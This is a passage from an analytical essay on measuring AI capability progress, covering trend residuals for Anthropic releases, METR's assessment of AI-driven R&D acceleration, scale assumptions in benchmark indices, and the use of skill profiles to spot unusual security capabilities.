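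A single release also has a residual, which here is its distance from the trend over time. Through Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the earlier pace. Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the normal error.

One release above the trend line can't show whether progress has sped up. Mythos Preview may have been a one-off jump, followed by progress at the old pace, or the start of a steeper trend. The two look the same until later models arrive, and even then the answer depends on which models are included in the fit. Between June and September, the AECI of Anthropic's released models rose from 169.9 (Fable 5) to 177.4 (Opus 5.5), or about 30 points a year, which is 2.2 times the old pace. The AECI of its unreleased models rose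 from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, or about 42 points a year, which is 3.1 times the old pace. Each rate is calculated from two endpoints a few months apart, so neither is precise.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

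The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to check success. It isn't evidence that models are improving twice as fast at deciding which research is worth doing, or at long projects whose goals change. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

After the assessment came out, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, using different groups of models and trend lines. One version that also fitted quite well had a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. In that version, the rate of progress increased but did not double.

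#### One trend for the whole field

Trends across developers have the same problem as pooled correlations. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. But nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), argues that only OpenAI sped up then. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

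nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks could have the same cause, large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, the later break would be weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit METR's, because AI coding agents became useful around the same time.

OpenAI's pretraining losses show an even sharper break. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once.

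The explanation matters for forecasts. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a log-perplexity of 0.732. At the new pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 to 0.68 in about two and a half to four months. At the old pace, that would take about one and a half to two and a half years. If gw is right, the new pace will last only until OpenAI has caught up.

### The right order, but not the right distances

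All of these slopes are meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise in the ECI from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Statisticians call a scale with this property an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius. Benchmark scores give little reason to think that capability can be measured on such a scale.

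Suppose three releases come out a year apart and score 50%, 80% and 95% on the same benchmark. To estimate capability from these scores, a researcher has to assume a curve that relates one to the other. The table shows the capability gaps between the releases under three common assumptions.

| Assumed curve | From 50% to 80% | From 80% to 95% | Second step compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30 | 15 | 0.50 times |
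| Cumulative bell curve | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 times |
| Logistic curve (used in the ECI) | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.12 times |

The releases are in the same order in every row, but progress slowed by half with the straight line, hardly changed with the bell curve, and sped up slightly with the logistic curve. The scores alone may not be enough to tell which is right, because Ho and colleagues found that a straight line predicted scores as well as a logistic curve.

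Adding more benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a harder test separates the second and third releases near the middle of its range, the estimate no longer depends on the flat end of a curve, but it does depend on how the scale links the two tests. The mix of tests can also change over time. If most of the new, hard benchmarks test maths and coding, models that are good at those subjects will seem to be improving faster in general.

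The choice of unit has a similar effect. When the ECI came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a developer whose models gain 10 points every year makes steady progress on the ECI, while the length of the tasks its models can handle quadruples each year.

Some comparisons hold on any scale that preserves the order of scores. If one developer takes six months to get from 150 to 160 and another takes a year, the first was faster over that stretch on any such scale. A sharp break in a trend is also fairly robust, because smoothly stretching the scale changes the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A slow increase in slope over several years is much weaker evidence, because a different scale could turn the curve into a straight line.

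Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* deals with part of this uncertainty by comparing several trend shapes, including a straight line, a line with a break, and exponential growth. The comparison tests whether the pace changed on a given scale, but it can't show that the scale is the right one.

### On trend overall, far above it in one skill

A hypothetical release scores 160 on a general index, exactly what the trend over time predicts for its date. The index is a weighted average of five skill scores. Each skill has its own scale, on which a typical model with a general score of 160 also scores 160. The last column shows how far models usually are from that typical score.

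| Skill | Weight in the index | Score | Residual | Typical size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 24% | 161 | +1 | 4 |
| Software engineering | 24% | 162 | +2 | 4 |
| Science | 24% | 163 | +3 | 5 |
| Office work | 24% | 150 | −10 | 10 |
| Finding and exploiting security flaws | 4% | 184 | +24 | 6 |

Someone who looks only at the index sees an ordinary release. The security skill has a weight of 4%, so its extra 24 points add less than 1 point to the total, and a weak result in office work more than cancels that gain. Perplexity might not differ at all, since the developer may have used the same pretrained model as in the previous release and only added RL on security tasks. In that case, the pretraining loss would be identical.

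A profile, meaning the five scores side by side, shows that the release is strongest in security and weakest in office work. To see whether either result is unusual, we have to compare the residuals with their typical sizes. Models often differ by 10 points in office work, so that result is unremarkable. The security residual is four times its typical size, which would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand releases if residuals followed a bell curve. We estimate the typical size from a limited number of models, so the odds are much less certain, but the result would still justify an immediate investigation.

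A residual does not measure danger, though. A second release that scored 184 in all five skills would have a security residual of zero, because its security skill would match what its general capability predicts. Yet it could find and exploit flaws as well as the first release, and it might be more dangerous because it would also be better at the other work an attack requires. In this case, the warning sign would be its index score, 24 points above the trend.

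Someone assessing risk therefore needs the security score itself and a threshold for concern. The residual shows whether the general index alone would have predicted that score. The example also assumes that somebody tested security. If nobody had, the first release would have looked ordinary by every method, and only the second would have raised suspicion.

### What a single scale does well

A general index can track models over years, even as evaluators replace individual tests. A profile from 2024 and one from 2026 may share hardly any useful tests, because the older models fail the new tests and the newer models have saturated the old ones. The ECI can still place both sets of models on one scale.

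An index is also usually less noisy than any one of the benchmarks in it. If 16 benchmarks each have an independent error of 4 points, their average has an error of 1 point. In practice the errors are partly shared, so the reduction is smaller.

Perhaps the best argument for an index is that it leaves less room for choosing which results to emphasize. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 skills and flags any residual large enough to occur by chance only 5% of the time. If the residuals are independent, an ordinary release has a 64% chance of getting at least one flag. A developer can then advertise whichever skill came out highest, and a critic can warn about the same one.

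An index whose tests and weights are fixed before the release avoids this. Epoch AI also limits selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable to the developer. Developers can still train for the tests, and Epoch AI warns that this may make some models look more capable than they are. It adds that open-weight developers may do this more aggressively.

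Scores on a shared index are only directly comparable if the models were tested under the same conditions. On Anthropic's chart, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that the Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Some of the 3-point gap may come from the difference in configuration.

Evaluators can also limit false alarms in a profile by choosing a few hazardous skills in advance. With three skills instead of 20, the chance of flagging an ordinary release falls from 64% to 14%. A stricter cut-off would lower that chance further but also miss more unusual releases.
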